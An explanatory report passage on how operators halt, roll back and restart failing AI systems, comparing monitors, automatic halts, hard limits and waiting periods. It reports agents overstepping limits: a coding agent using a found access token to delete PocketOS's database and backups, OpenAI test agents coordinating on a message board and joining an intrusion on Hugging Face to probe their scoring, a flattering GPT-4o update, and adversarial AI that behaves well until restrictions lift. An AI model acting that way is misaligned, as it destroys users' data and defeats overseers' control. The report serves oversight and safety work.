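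Installing the code in stages didn't help, probably because no flagged orders reached the router until the exchange's programme began. On the morning the programme began, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. These e-mails were a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

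When the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it would have to buy back. No change to the software could have removed these positions, which caused the $460 million loss.

### Damage that outlasts the reversal

The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file for its Windows software at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and reverted it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). That took 78 minutes, about 12 times faster than the quickest response among the AI failures described earlier, but by then the file had reached most or all of the computers it would harm. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

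The file required CrowdStrike's software to check 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. Looking for the missing one, it read memory outside its list, and Windows crashed. The software loads early during startup, so a restarted machine could crash again before downloading the corrected file. For those machines, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) told customers to start Windows in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted computers could also need a recovery key. About 99% of the usual number of machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

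CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but not this kind of file. Four earlier files of the same type had worked because none used the 21st piece of data. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to only 1% of computers for the same 78 minutes, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for these files.

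AI agents can do lasting damage even faster. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working on a task in a test environment and ran in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the backups were also erased.

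Railway, which hosted the database, published its own version of events in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account, and used it to send Railway a delete command. Someone deleting the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but the interface the agent used deleted it immediately.

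Three days later, PocketOS's founder said that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. A good copy of the data saved PocketOS, and restoring an earlier version of the model would not have brought anything back. Another company may have been less lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

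Money can be just as hard to recover. In February 2026, a cryptocurrency bot called Lobstar Wilde sent all its tokens to a stranger on X. They were then worth about $250,000, according to Sikder (2026) in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. In a post quoted by ForkLog, the bot said it had meant to give four dollars. Its owner could switch it off or replace its model, but only the recipient could return the tokens.

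The operator usually has to make repairs like these one victim at a time. In the earlier example of a fault that harms 2% of sessions, a three-hour response at full release leaves 25,000 harmed sessions. If one in ten of those ended with a deleted file or a mistaken payment, and each took an hour to fix, the repairs would take 2,500 hours after the rollback, more than a year's work for one person.

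### Undoing an agent's actions

Researchers are trying to make more agent actions reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which is the text the model is working from, and the agent's effects on the outside world. An operator can always delete recent text from the context, but can reverse effects on the world only if each action has an inverse.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's work and any changes to a controlled environment, and lets the agent restore both together to an earlier checkpoint. Before going back, the agent notes what it has learned, such as which ideas were wrong, so that it doesn't repeat them. The system can't recall an e-mail that has already left the controlled environment.

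If an action has no exact inverse, a compensating action may be good enough. This idea comes from a 1987 database design called a saga, which pairs each step of a long task with a second step that makes up for it. If a travel booking fails at the last step, for example, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, perhaps for a fee. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent systems that use similar methods. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS records the actions taken, and a separate undo agent can reverse them.

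Before the agent acts, Kang and colleagues' own system looks for a way to undo the action. People first write down which actions reverse or compensate for which others, and how completely. The system then scores the planned action by the weakest step needed to undo it, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 out of 1.

They tested this on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, using six models. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but the two strongest did worse there. One of those two, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop's tasks. A likely reason is that customers often want something that can't be cleanly undone, so an agent that avoids such actions can't help them. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented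 harm, so we can't tell from them whether the safety gained was worth the lost work.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say that something can be restored exactly only if someone saved the complete earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. They used these three conditions to sort 536 tools that agents can call.

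| Class | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Impossible, as with disclosed information or data deleted without a copy | 115 |

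Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are labelled irreversible. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI system, agreed with 75 and chose a more severe class for 67, so the table may understate how hard the tools' changes are to undo. The counts also don't show how often agents use each tool.

Disclosure is the clearest example of an action that can't be undone, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. OpenAI had this problem when its test model posted results publicly.

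Even a reversible action can be hard to undo if someone has built on it. In one test, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed another paragraph. When the researchers restored the copy saved before both changes, they removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's work. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's edit when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file as it was for a person to sort out when they were on the same line.

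They found a similar problem with Git, a program that records successive versions of code. If a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's version from the record and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it.

Restoring a whole service from a backup creates this problem on a larger scale. The invented service in the example handles 1.25 million sessions during the three-hour fault. Returning every customer's files to their state before the fault would repair the 25,000 harmed sessions, but it would also erase any work saved in the other 1.225 million.

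Agents that run for weeks and keep a memory are harder still to repair. An agent might store a false instruction from an attacker and act on it many times before anyone notices. Returning to an earlier model wouldn't help much, because the instruction would still be in the agent's memory. To undo the results, the operator needs a record of which actions depended on that instruction. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments.

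### No suitable version to return to

A rollback also needs enough machines to run the old version. Suppose the operator of the invented service moves most of its machines to the new model after full release, leaving the old one with capacity for two million sessions a day. After an immediate rollback, the service could handle only a fifth of its usual traffic. A blue/green deployment avoids this if the operator keeps the old environment in place, but the operator must then pay for mostly idle machines.

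The longer the operator waits to roll back, the less likely the old model is to be a suitable replacement. Customers may have written programs that rely on the new model's abilities or the format of its answers. The old model may also have a security weakness that the new one fixed, and attackers may have since learned about it. If the operator has retired the old model, engineers would have to reinstall it and test it with software that has changed since.

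Sometimes the cause lies outside the model. Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault affected older models such as Opus 3 as well as newer ones, so switching to older weights would not have fixed it. In the PocketOS case, a different model might have behaved better, but the token would still have given it control of the whole account. Railway fixed its part of the problem by adding the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used.

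Models with openly published weights are the extreme case, because the developer can neither halt nor roll back the copies other people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can keep running it, change it or pass it on. The developer can remove the original files and publish a better version, but can't make anyone switch. Each company that hosts the model for others would have to decide whether to replace it, and someone who wanted to misuse the old version would have no reason to give it up.

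### Users who miss the old version

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and cut off most users' access to the older model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI later set a final shutdown date of 13 February 2026. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* reports that OpenAI built some of GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, but some users still mourned the original.

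*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of such reactions by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, the switch to GPT-5 and a February 2023 update to Replika, an AI companion app. The Replika update abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children.

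| Update | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Mentions of mental health among posts expressing attachment-related loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. The larger rise for Replika fits its role as a companion, but OpenAI had announced its update in advance, which may have softened the reaction. The study measured the language of posts and didn't diagnose anyone, and people who post on these forums are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users.

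*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a separate survey by the same researchers, in which Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their AI companion more than the loss of a favourite app, brand or car, but less than the loss of a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that the reaction is more than ordinary annoyance at a changed product.

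Both updates discussed on Reddit introduced something new, so they are only indirect evidence about rollbacks. But a user who has grown used to a model's personality loses it whether the model is updated or rolled back. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, before most people could have become attached to it. After a year, the same rollback might have met much more resistance, especially since many users enjoyed the flattery.

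Protests can also partly reverse a company's safety change. According to *AI Gossip* (2025), Replika's parent company eventually restored some of the erotic roleplay features for paying users.

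## Which monitoring designs hold up when failure comes without warning?

An operator can't count on an early warning or a clean rollback, so it helps to compare safeguards by how much the worst-case loss depends on how soon someone notices the failure. With user reports, it depends on this almost entirely. Reports are cheap and can reveal nearly any kind of fault, but the loss keeps growing until the operator acts on the reports. A hard limit is a cap that a program checks before each action, whether or not anyone has noticed a failure. It works immediately, but only against harms that someone anticipated.

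The table compares seven designs on one hypothetical case. A service handles 10 million sessions a day, and a failure suddenly starts affecting 1% of them, or about 4,167 an hour. Each affected session ends in an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file.

| Design | Setting in this example | Harmed sessions | If nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | 16 hours to respond | 67,000 | Harm continues at full speed |
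| Graded sample of traffic | 14 minutes to the alarm, 15 more to act | 2,000 | Harm continues at full speed |
| Check on every output | Blocks 90% of harmful actions | 417 an hour | Harm continues at a tenth of the speed |
| Automatic halt | Five minutes from the start of the failure | 350 | The halt still works if its trigger responds to the failure |
| Standing cap on exposure | 10% of traffic on the failing version | 417 an hour | Harm continues at a tenth of the speed |
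| Hard limit | 50 irreversible actions an hour | 50 an hour | Harm continues at about a eightieth of the speed |
| Waiting period | 48 hours before an action becomes final | None for 48 hours | Harm then begins at full speed |

### Designs that depend on noticing

User reports don't interrupt anyone's work, because the service runs normally until a person has read the complaints and decided to act, but this delays the response. The 16 hours in the table is the time xAI took to halt Grok in July 2025, the shortest response among the AI failures described earlier. Periodic evaluations also cause delay. If the operator runs its tests once a week, a new failure will continue for three and a half days on average before the next test. Even if that test detects it immediately, the failure would already have harmed about 350,000 sessions.

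Grading a sample of live traffic reduces the detection delay to minutes if the grader can recognise the fault. In the earlier calculation, the delay was 14 minutes for a service that grades 1% of its sessions and accepts one false alarm every ten days. If the grader can't recognise the fault, the operator still has to wait for complaints.

A check on every output can block a harmful action before it takes effect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or a human review. The monitor is often a frontier AI agent that reads another agent's actions and written reasoning. If the monitor blocks 90% of harmful actions, 417 an hour still get through, though the sudden rise in blocked actions should alert the operator.

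Checking every session also produces many false alarms on ordinary days. Suppose 0.1% of 10 million daily sessions are bad, and the check catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 0.1% of good ones. It would block about 9,000 bad sessions and 10,000 good ones every day. The 90% catch rate is assumed from known failures and could be much lower for a new one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that frontier models are generally getting harder to monitor.

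### Automatic halts

An automatic halt requires no human decision during a failure. A program monitors a quantity, such as deletions per minute, and stops the service when it crosses a threshold. If the operator has shown in drills that the service stops within five minutes of the start of a failure, the loss is at most about 350 sessions.

An automatic halt can catch only failures that change the quantity it measures. In August 2015, the market-wide circuit breaker didn't trip because the official index was out of date. An AI service could have the same problem if its halt depended on error codes and the model deleted the wrong files without producing any.

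False halts are also more disruptive than false alarms. Stopping the invented service for ten minutes interrupts about 69,000 sessions, roughly 200 times as many as the failure harms in five minutes. That much disruption may be justified to protect customers' only copies of their files, but it would be far too much if it only prevented a few clumsy answers.

### A test with 400 trading agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested an automatic halt and hard limits on AI agents in a simulated stock market. They first reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents built on language models. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to reason, and none of the seven with public code enforced a position or loss limit outside the model.

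TradingAgents, the most widely used of these designs, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. At the invented service, the failure would harm about 280 sessions in four minutes. Asking a model what to do before halting the service would therefore use up most of the five minutes in the table.

Wang and Saxena showed market snapshots to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash to find out how the agents would behave. Each model held 300 shares in a company. When an unsourced headline reported an investigation into the company's accounts, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. Without a headline, Luna didn't trade, but DeepSeek often sold after a sharp fall if its shares were already losing money.

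Wang and Saxena then built a market in one share, worth $100, and ran it for an hour at a time. Some simulated traders knew the share's value and bought when it was cheap. Hundreds of agents, each with 300 shares, followed the behaviour measured in the models and made one decision every four minutes. The researchers ran each setting 50 times with three different shocks:

- a fake headline, which on its own lowered the price by 0.1%
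- a large sale by an outside seller, which lowered it by 2.6%
- a larger and faster sale, modelled on the flash crash of 2010, which lowered it by 9.2%

The fake headline caused the price to fall by at least 5% in only 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, but in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300 or more. The agents' orders all arrived within one four-minute cycle, faster than the other traders could buy. In the 2010-style crash, 400 agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and it reached 35.9% when the agents were faster, making a decision every minute.

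The automatic halt, which Wang and Saxena call a "fast path", froze new orders for ten minutes whenever a one-minute price fall exceeded three standard deviations of the price's movement in a calm minute. The halt triggered without input from any model. The hard limits capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. The table shows the average of the deepest falls.

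| Setting | Fake headline | Large sale | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Most of the reduction in crashes came from the fast path. With hard limits alone, 6% of the fake-headline runs still ended in a crash, because the agents sold before they had lost any money. The limits applied to each agent's losses and holdings, but the harm came from many agents selling at once. In a separate test, each agent split its sale into four orders spread over one cycle, which has a similar effect to limiting how fast it can sell. This prevented every headline crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

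The action a limit triggers also matters. Wang and Saxena tried a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares at a 3% loss instead of just halting its trading. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

The fast path also substantially disrupted normal trading. In hours without any shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents, which traded more, 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could have been unable to place orders for up to 24 minutes of an average calm hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the halts to 0.2 an hour for the DeepSeek agents and 1.5 for the Gemini agents. With both controls on, the Gemini agents traded less than half as much as before, partly because the 300-share cap stopped them buying more.

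Halts could trap investors in a share that really has lost value. Wang and Saxena tested this with an 8% fall in the share's true value. Without controls, the agents' selling pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had kept their shares. With both controls, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

The simulated market had only one share and simple agents, so the exact numbers probably don't carry over to a real exchange. The overall result seems more robust. Across 15 variations of the market and the agents, the two controls together kept the deepest fall within about 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. Exchanges' own price bands did much worse. They didn't pause trading in any of 300 headline runs, because the average price that sets the band fell along with the share price.

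### Limits already in place when the failure starts

A standing cap limits the damage from a sudden failure by keeping exposure low all the time. The operator might keep 90% of traffic on an older model, limit how many agents can run at once, or give each agent only the permissions its task needs. Keeping most customers on an older model denies them improvements and requires the operator to run two systems. Restricting agents' money and permissions often has smaller drawbacks. The Lobstar Wilde bot couldn't have given away about $250,000 if its owner had kept only a few dollars in its wallet.

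A hard limit goes further by checking each action. If the service allows 50 irreversible actions an hour across all sessions, at most 50 of the 4,167 that the failing system attempts each hour take effect. Over 16 hours, that is at most 800 instead of 67,000. The total still grows until someone notices. An operator can cap it with a fixed allowance that only a person can renew. If the allowance is 200 actions, no more than 200 can take effect before someone renews it, even if the failure continues for a month.

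The limit also blocks customers who have done nothing wrong. If they normally request 30 irreversible actions an hour, the failure would add 4,167 requests to theirs, and the limit would allow only 50 of the total. On average, fewer than one of the customers' requests would succeed each hour. But the failure would be very easy to detect, because it would use up each hour's allowance in about 43 seconds.

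American brokers have to use limits like these. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 for firms that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders with an implausible price or size and apparent duplicates.

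These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so customers can't raise their own limits. The broker has to review them at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify them. The equivalent for an AI agent is a limit that a separate program enforces and the model can't change. Wang and Saxena add that the program should get its figures from the broker or exchange and not from text the model has read, because an attacker may have written that text.

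Requiring limits by rule doesn't guarantee that they work. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight Capital lost control of its router in 2012, and the SEC found that the firm had broken the rule.

Limits can fail in practice, as they did at Citigroup's London-based securities business on 2 May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion but let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

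*Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, describes hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. One order set off 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks. The alert window showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling through the rest. There was no hard block on the total size of an order, although the equivalent desk in New York had one.

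Two teams were also supposed to be monitoring orders. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The other team, covering for colleagues on leave, didn't react to 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The algorithm's schedule probably did more to limit the loss than either team. It was designed to spread the sales over the day, so the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it had received when the trader noticed the mistake after about 15 minutes.

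### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets people cancel an irreversible action if they notice the failure before the period ends. If the invented service waits 48 hours before each deletion becomes final, an operator who responds after 16 hours can cancel all 67,000 deletions. An operator who takes three days, as OpenAI did to make its first correction to GPT-4o, will lose the roughly 100,000 files deleted in the first 24 hours.

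Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the website's 48-hour delay would also cover the programming interface, which the agent had used to delete PocketOS's database. Abdelwahab explains that many of the company's protections were built into the parts of the product that people click through, whereas agents tend to use the programming interface. A waiting period therefore has to cover every route to the same action. It also has to be out of the agent's control, since an agent with permission to skip the delay could repeat the mistake.

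Customers usually notice quickly when a live database disappears, so 48 hours is generous. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. But 48 hours may be too short if the agent deletes old tax records that nobody opens until the following year.

Waiting also causes problems when the AI is working normally. The operator has to store data that customers wanted to delete, and a customer may have a good reason to want it gone at once. Many actions can't wait two days. A delayed share trade may be worthless, and people expect a chatbot to answer right away.

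### Tiered breakers for markets of agents

Several of these designs could work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes circuit breakers for future markets in which AI agents trade services. The breakers would monitor for a sudden rise in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a rapid increase in new tools.

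The response would come in tiers. The mildest would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents or one part of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity across the system. Any halt would automatically trigger an analysis, and full operation would resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

The main advantage of tiers is that false alarms become less disruptive. Slowing down 1% of the invented service for ten minutes affects about 700 sessions, compared with 69,000 for a full halt, so the operator can set a much more sensitive threshold. But a sudden failure could get past a mild response before anyone moves to the next tier, so the breaker should be able to go straight to a full pause. Tomašev and colleagues don't suggest specific thresholds or test the proposal, so it is hard to say how well it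 would work.

Agents might also rush to act before a pause, as investors can when prices near the threshold for a trading halt. Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the details of monitoring from the agents. This may reduce the risk, although agents could still learn the thresholds from experience. They also point out that stopping one agent isn't enough if it has passed tasks to others. The operator needs a record of those tasks to stop them too.

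### When every copy fails at once

Copies of a model have the same weights and tend to fail on the same inputs, so splitting traffic among them helps if a server breaks but is unlikely to reduce the harm when the model itself fails. With ten copies, the failure in the example still harms 4,167 sessions an hour.

If the operator uses ten different models and only one fails, the figure drops to 417. But failures become more frequent. If each model independently has a 1% chance of failing suddenly in a given month, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of the ten will fail. The expected harm is the same as with one model, but the operator has exchanged a rare large loss for more frequent small ones. This is worthwhile if the service can survive the small losses but not the large one.

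Different models may not fail independently, though. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a mixture of the three models crashed the market after the fake headline in 92% of runs with 200 agents, about as often as DeepSeek alone. All three models tended to sell on the headline, so mixing them made little difference. In the 2010-style crash, the market fell 12.8% with 400 mixed agents, compared with 17.3% with DeepSeek alone. The mixture helped there because a third of the agents followed Luna, which didn't sell when prices fell.

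Tests with real hoaxes gave similarly mixed results. All three models sold their shares after reading a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. When they read a false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, but Luna usually held its shares and wrote that the report needed confirmation.

Wang and Saxena also cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for this is:

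**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Here *n* is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the study's figure follows this formula, ρ is about 0.68, and adding more forecasters of the same kind would never raise the effective number above 1.5.

Correlated failures are a problem for monitors as well. Tomašev and colleagues argue that layers of defence are robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may make the same error in the same situation. A simple limit on deletions can also fail, but not because the model misinterpreted a customer's request.

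### Choosing the limits

A critic might object that hard limits only replace the problem of predicting failures with the problem of choosing the right limit. Citigroup's case gives this objection some support. The firm had a hard limit on each stock in an order, but had set it at $2 billion, more than 30 times the value of the whole order the trader intended. It later reduced the limit to $250 million.

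Many brokers make similar mistakes. The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds for their business, did not record why they chose them, or failed to reverse temporary increases. Some exempted certain types of order, and others looked at each control separately and missed the total. An AI service could easily make that last mistake. If it lets each of 10,000 business customers delete five files an hour, it allows 50,000 deletions an hour in total.

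Even so, choosing a limit is easier than predicting a failure. The operator needs to know how much the service normally does and how much harm is tolerable, but not when a failure will come or what will cause it. Normal use is easy to measure. Suppose customers request 30 irreversible actions an hour on average, independently of one another. The table shows how often different limits would block a legitimate request, and how much harm each would allow during a 16-hour failure.

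| Hourly limit | How often it blocks a legitimate request | Most irreversible harms in 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | About once every 31 hours | 640 |
| 50 | About once every 20 weeks | 800 |
| 60 | Less than once a century | 960 |

The operator doesn't need a precise limit, because any value between 50 and 60 would rarely inconvenience anyone and would still prevent about 99% of the harm. Real requests often come in bursts, for example when many customers close their accounts at the end of a month, so the limit might have to be higher or vary with the date. FINRA's examples of good practice include testing that hard blocks trigger and restoring the original limits after temporary increases.

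Deciding what to count is harder than setting a limit on it. Programs can count deletions, payments and messages before they happen, but nobody has a similar way to count flattery or subtly bad advice. The operator can limit those harms by capping how many people use a new version, but otherwise still depends on someone noticing them.

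## Who should stop a system, and how should it restart?

Where no hard limit applies, someone has to decide to stop a failing system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm. In 972 of them (80%), nothing interrupted the system during the harm. In 340 of those 972, someone could have stopped it but didn't.

These figures are rough because quiet, successful halts rarely reach an incident database, and because in 273 of the 972 cases the two models gave different answers about whether a stop had been available. The 241 stops are easier to interpret. Companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and infrastructure providers cut the system off in 34. Only 32 stops came from a technical mechanism acting in real time.

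### Rules and judgement

When people have discretion over whether to halt a system, most of the delay comes from deciding. In March 2020, CME staff took about a minute to stop futures trading by hand, because the rules already specified when to halt. By contrast, xAI's staff had probably known about Grok's antisemitic posts for at least three hours before they disabled the bot.

Staff have reason to hesitate before stopping a system, because a halt hurts their employer immediately, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. Perez points out that the developer usually knows most about a system and also has money and a reputation at stake in keeping it running. The evidence can also be ambiguous, as it was on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to stop the cybersecurity test that later led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

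People can hesitate to stop a system even when the danger is obvious and they have no money at stake. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Everyone there was allowed to press the marked stop button, but nobody was specifically responsible for doing so. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he died ten days later.

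Judgement has advantages when a failure is unfamiliar or an alarm may be false. Suppose an alarm suggests that a fault is harming 1% of sessions at the invented service. Staff can halt the service while they check, which interrupts every session, or check while it runs, which harms 1% of sessions if the alarm is real. If the check takes equally long either way, halting first does less damage when:

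**chance that the alarm is real > 1 ÷ (harm rate × severity)**

Severity here means how many times worse a harmed session is than an interrupted one. The values in the table are only illustrative.

| Harm | Severity | Halt first if the chance of a real failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy answer | 10 | Never worthwhile |
| Mistaken payment | 500 | 20% |
| Deletion of a customer's only copy of a file | 10,000 | 1% |

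For the deletions, a halt is worthwhile even if nearly 99 alarms in 100 are false. An operator can work this out in advance and set an automatic halt for harms of this kind. For less clear cases, it could set the service to stop unless staff overrule the alarm within five minutes. Perez describes a hardware version of this idea, in which processors stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation.

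### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and argues that the right kind of halt depends on the cause. Some of these catastrophes would be accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from one another ends the problem, so an automatic circuit breaker with a quick reset suits this case.

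Other cases would involve an AI system that deliberately resists control. It can adapt to each countermeasure, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps. The authorities would first isolate particular systems, then cut off data centres and networks, and finally shut down critical infrastructure such as power. Each step would need approval at a higher level and would stay in place until people had verified that the threat was gone. Automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the last step because a false alarm could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

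The two are hard to tell apart in time. Gruetzemacher acknowledges some overlap but leaves detection and verification outside the paper's scope. In one of the paper's accidental scenarios, systems behave in ways that look hostile but result from their complexity.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it can be to classify an incident. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face saw this as a hostile intrusion. Investigators concluded a month later that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion long before that, without knowing who was behind it.

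An operator can therefore act before it knows the cause, but it may guess wrong. If it mistakes an adversary for an accident, the breaker resets and the agent gets another chance to do harm. The opposite mistake lets harm from an accident continue while people seek approval for each step.

A reasonable compromise is to halt the system automatically but require a person to restart it. The operator can look for signs of deliberate resistance after the harm has stopped. Waiting for a person makes every accidental halt longer, which is tolerable for most chatbots but much less so for a system that runs a power grid.

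### How to restart

When a stock exchange reopens a share after a halt, it normally holds an auction. Traders submit orders during the halt, but no trades take place. The exchange then picks the price at which the most shares can change hands. In this invented example, it would reopen the share at 49.

| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
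| 50 | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| 49 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| 48 | 600 | 200 | 200 |

The auction lets the exchange find a workable price before anyone trades at it. The exchange doesn't need to know why the share price fell, because the lower price may be correct. An AI operator has no equivalent test of whether its service is ready to restart, and restarting an unrepaired system will probably bring the failure back.

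The operator needs to find the cause before restarting the system. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026 without fully understanding the earlier warning signs, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

Finding a cause can take a long time. Anthropic needed over a week to confirm Claude Code's caching bug. Customers don't necessarily have to wait that long, because the operator can run an older version or switch off the affected tool if it has good reason to think the failure can't occur in that setup.

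The next step is to test the fix by replaying the inputs that caused the failure, along with variations on them. This requires records from before the halt, and Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy them.

Anthropic went through a restart of this kind in June 2026. The US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method, and the government validated the fix. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Blocking one known method doesn't rule out others, which is a reason to restore access gradually.

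Suppose the invented service restarts with 1% of traffic after a failure that harmed 1% of sessions. By the rule of three, 300 clean sessions, or about four minutes of traffic, would rule out a return at the old rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean sessions, or about seven hours. If the failure needs a rare trigger, clean sessions without that trigger are little evidence that it is fixed. An adversarial system might also behave well until the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting in a "safe mode" until people have verified that the threat is gone.

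Someone other than the team running the service should approve the restart, because that team is under pressure to restore it. The approver could be a safety manager inside the company or an outside regulator. But an approver who would be blamed only for restarting too early may wait too long, so the operator should write down the conditions for restarting before any failure happens.

### Who can legally order a halt?

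Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence.

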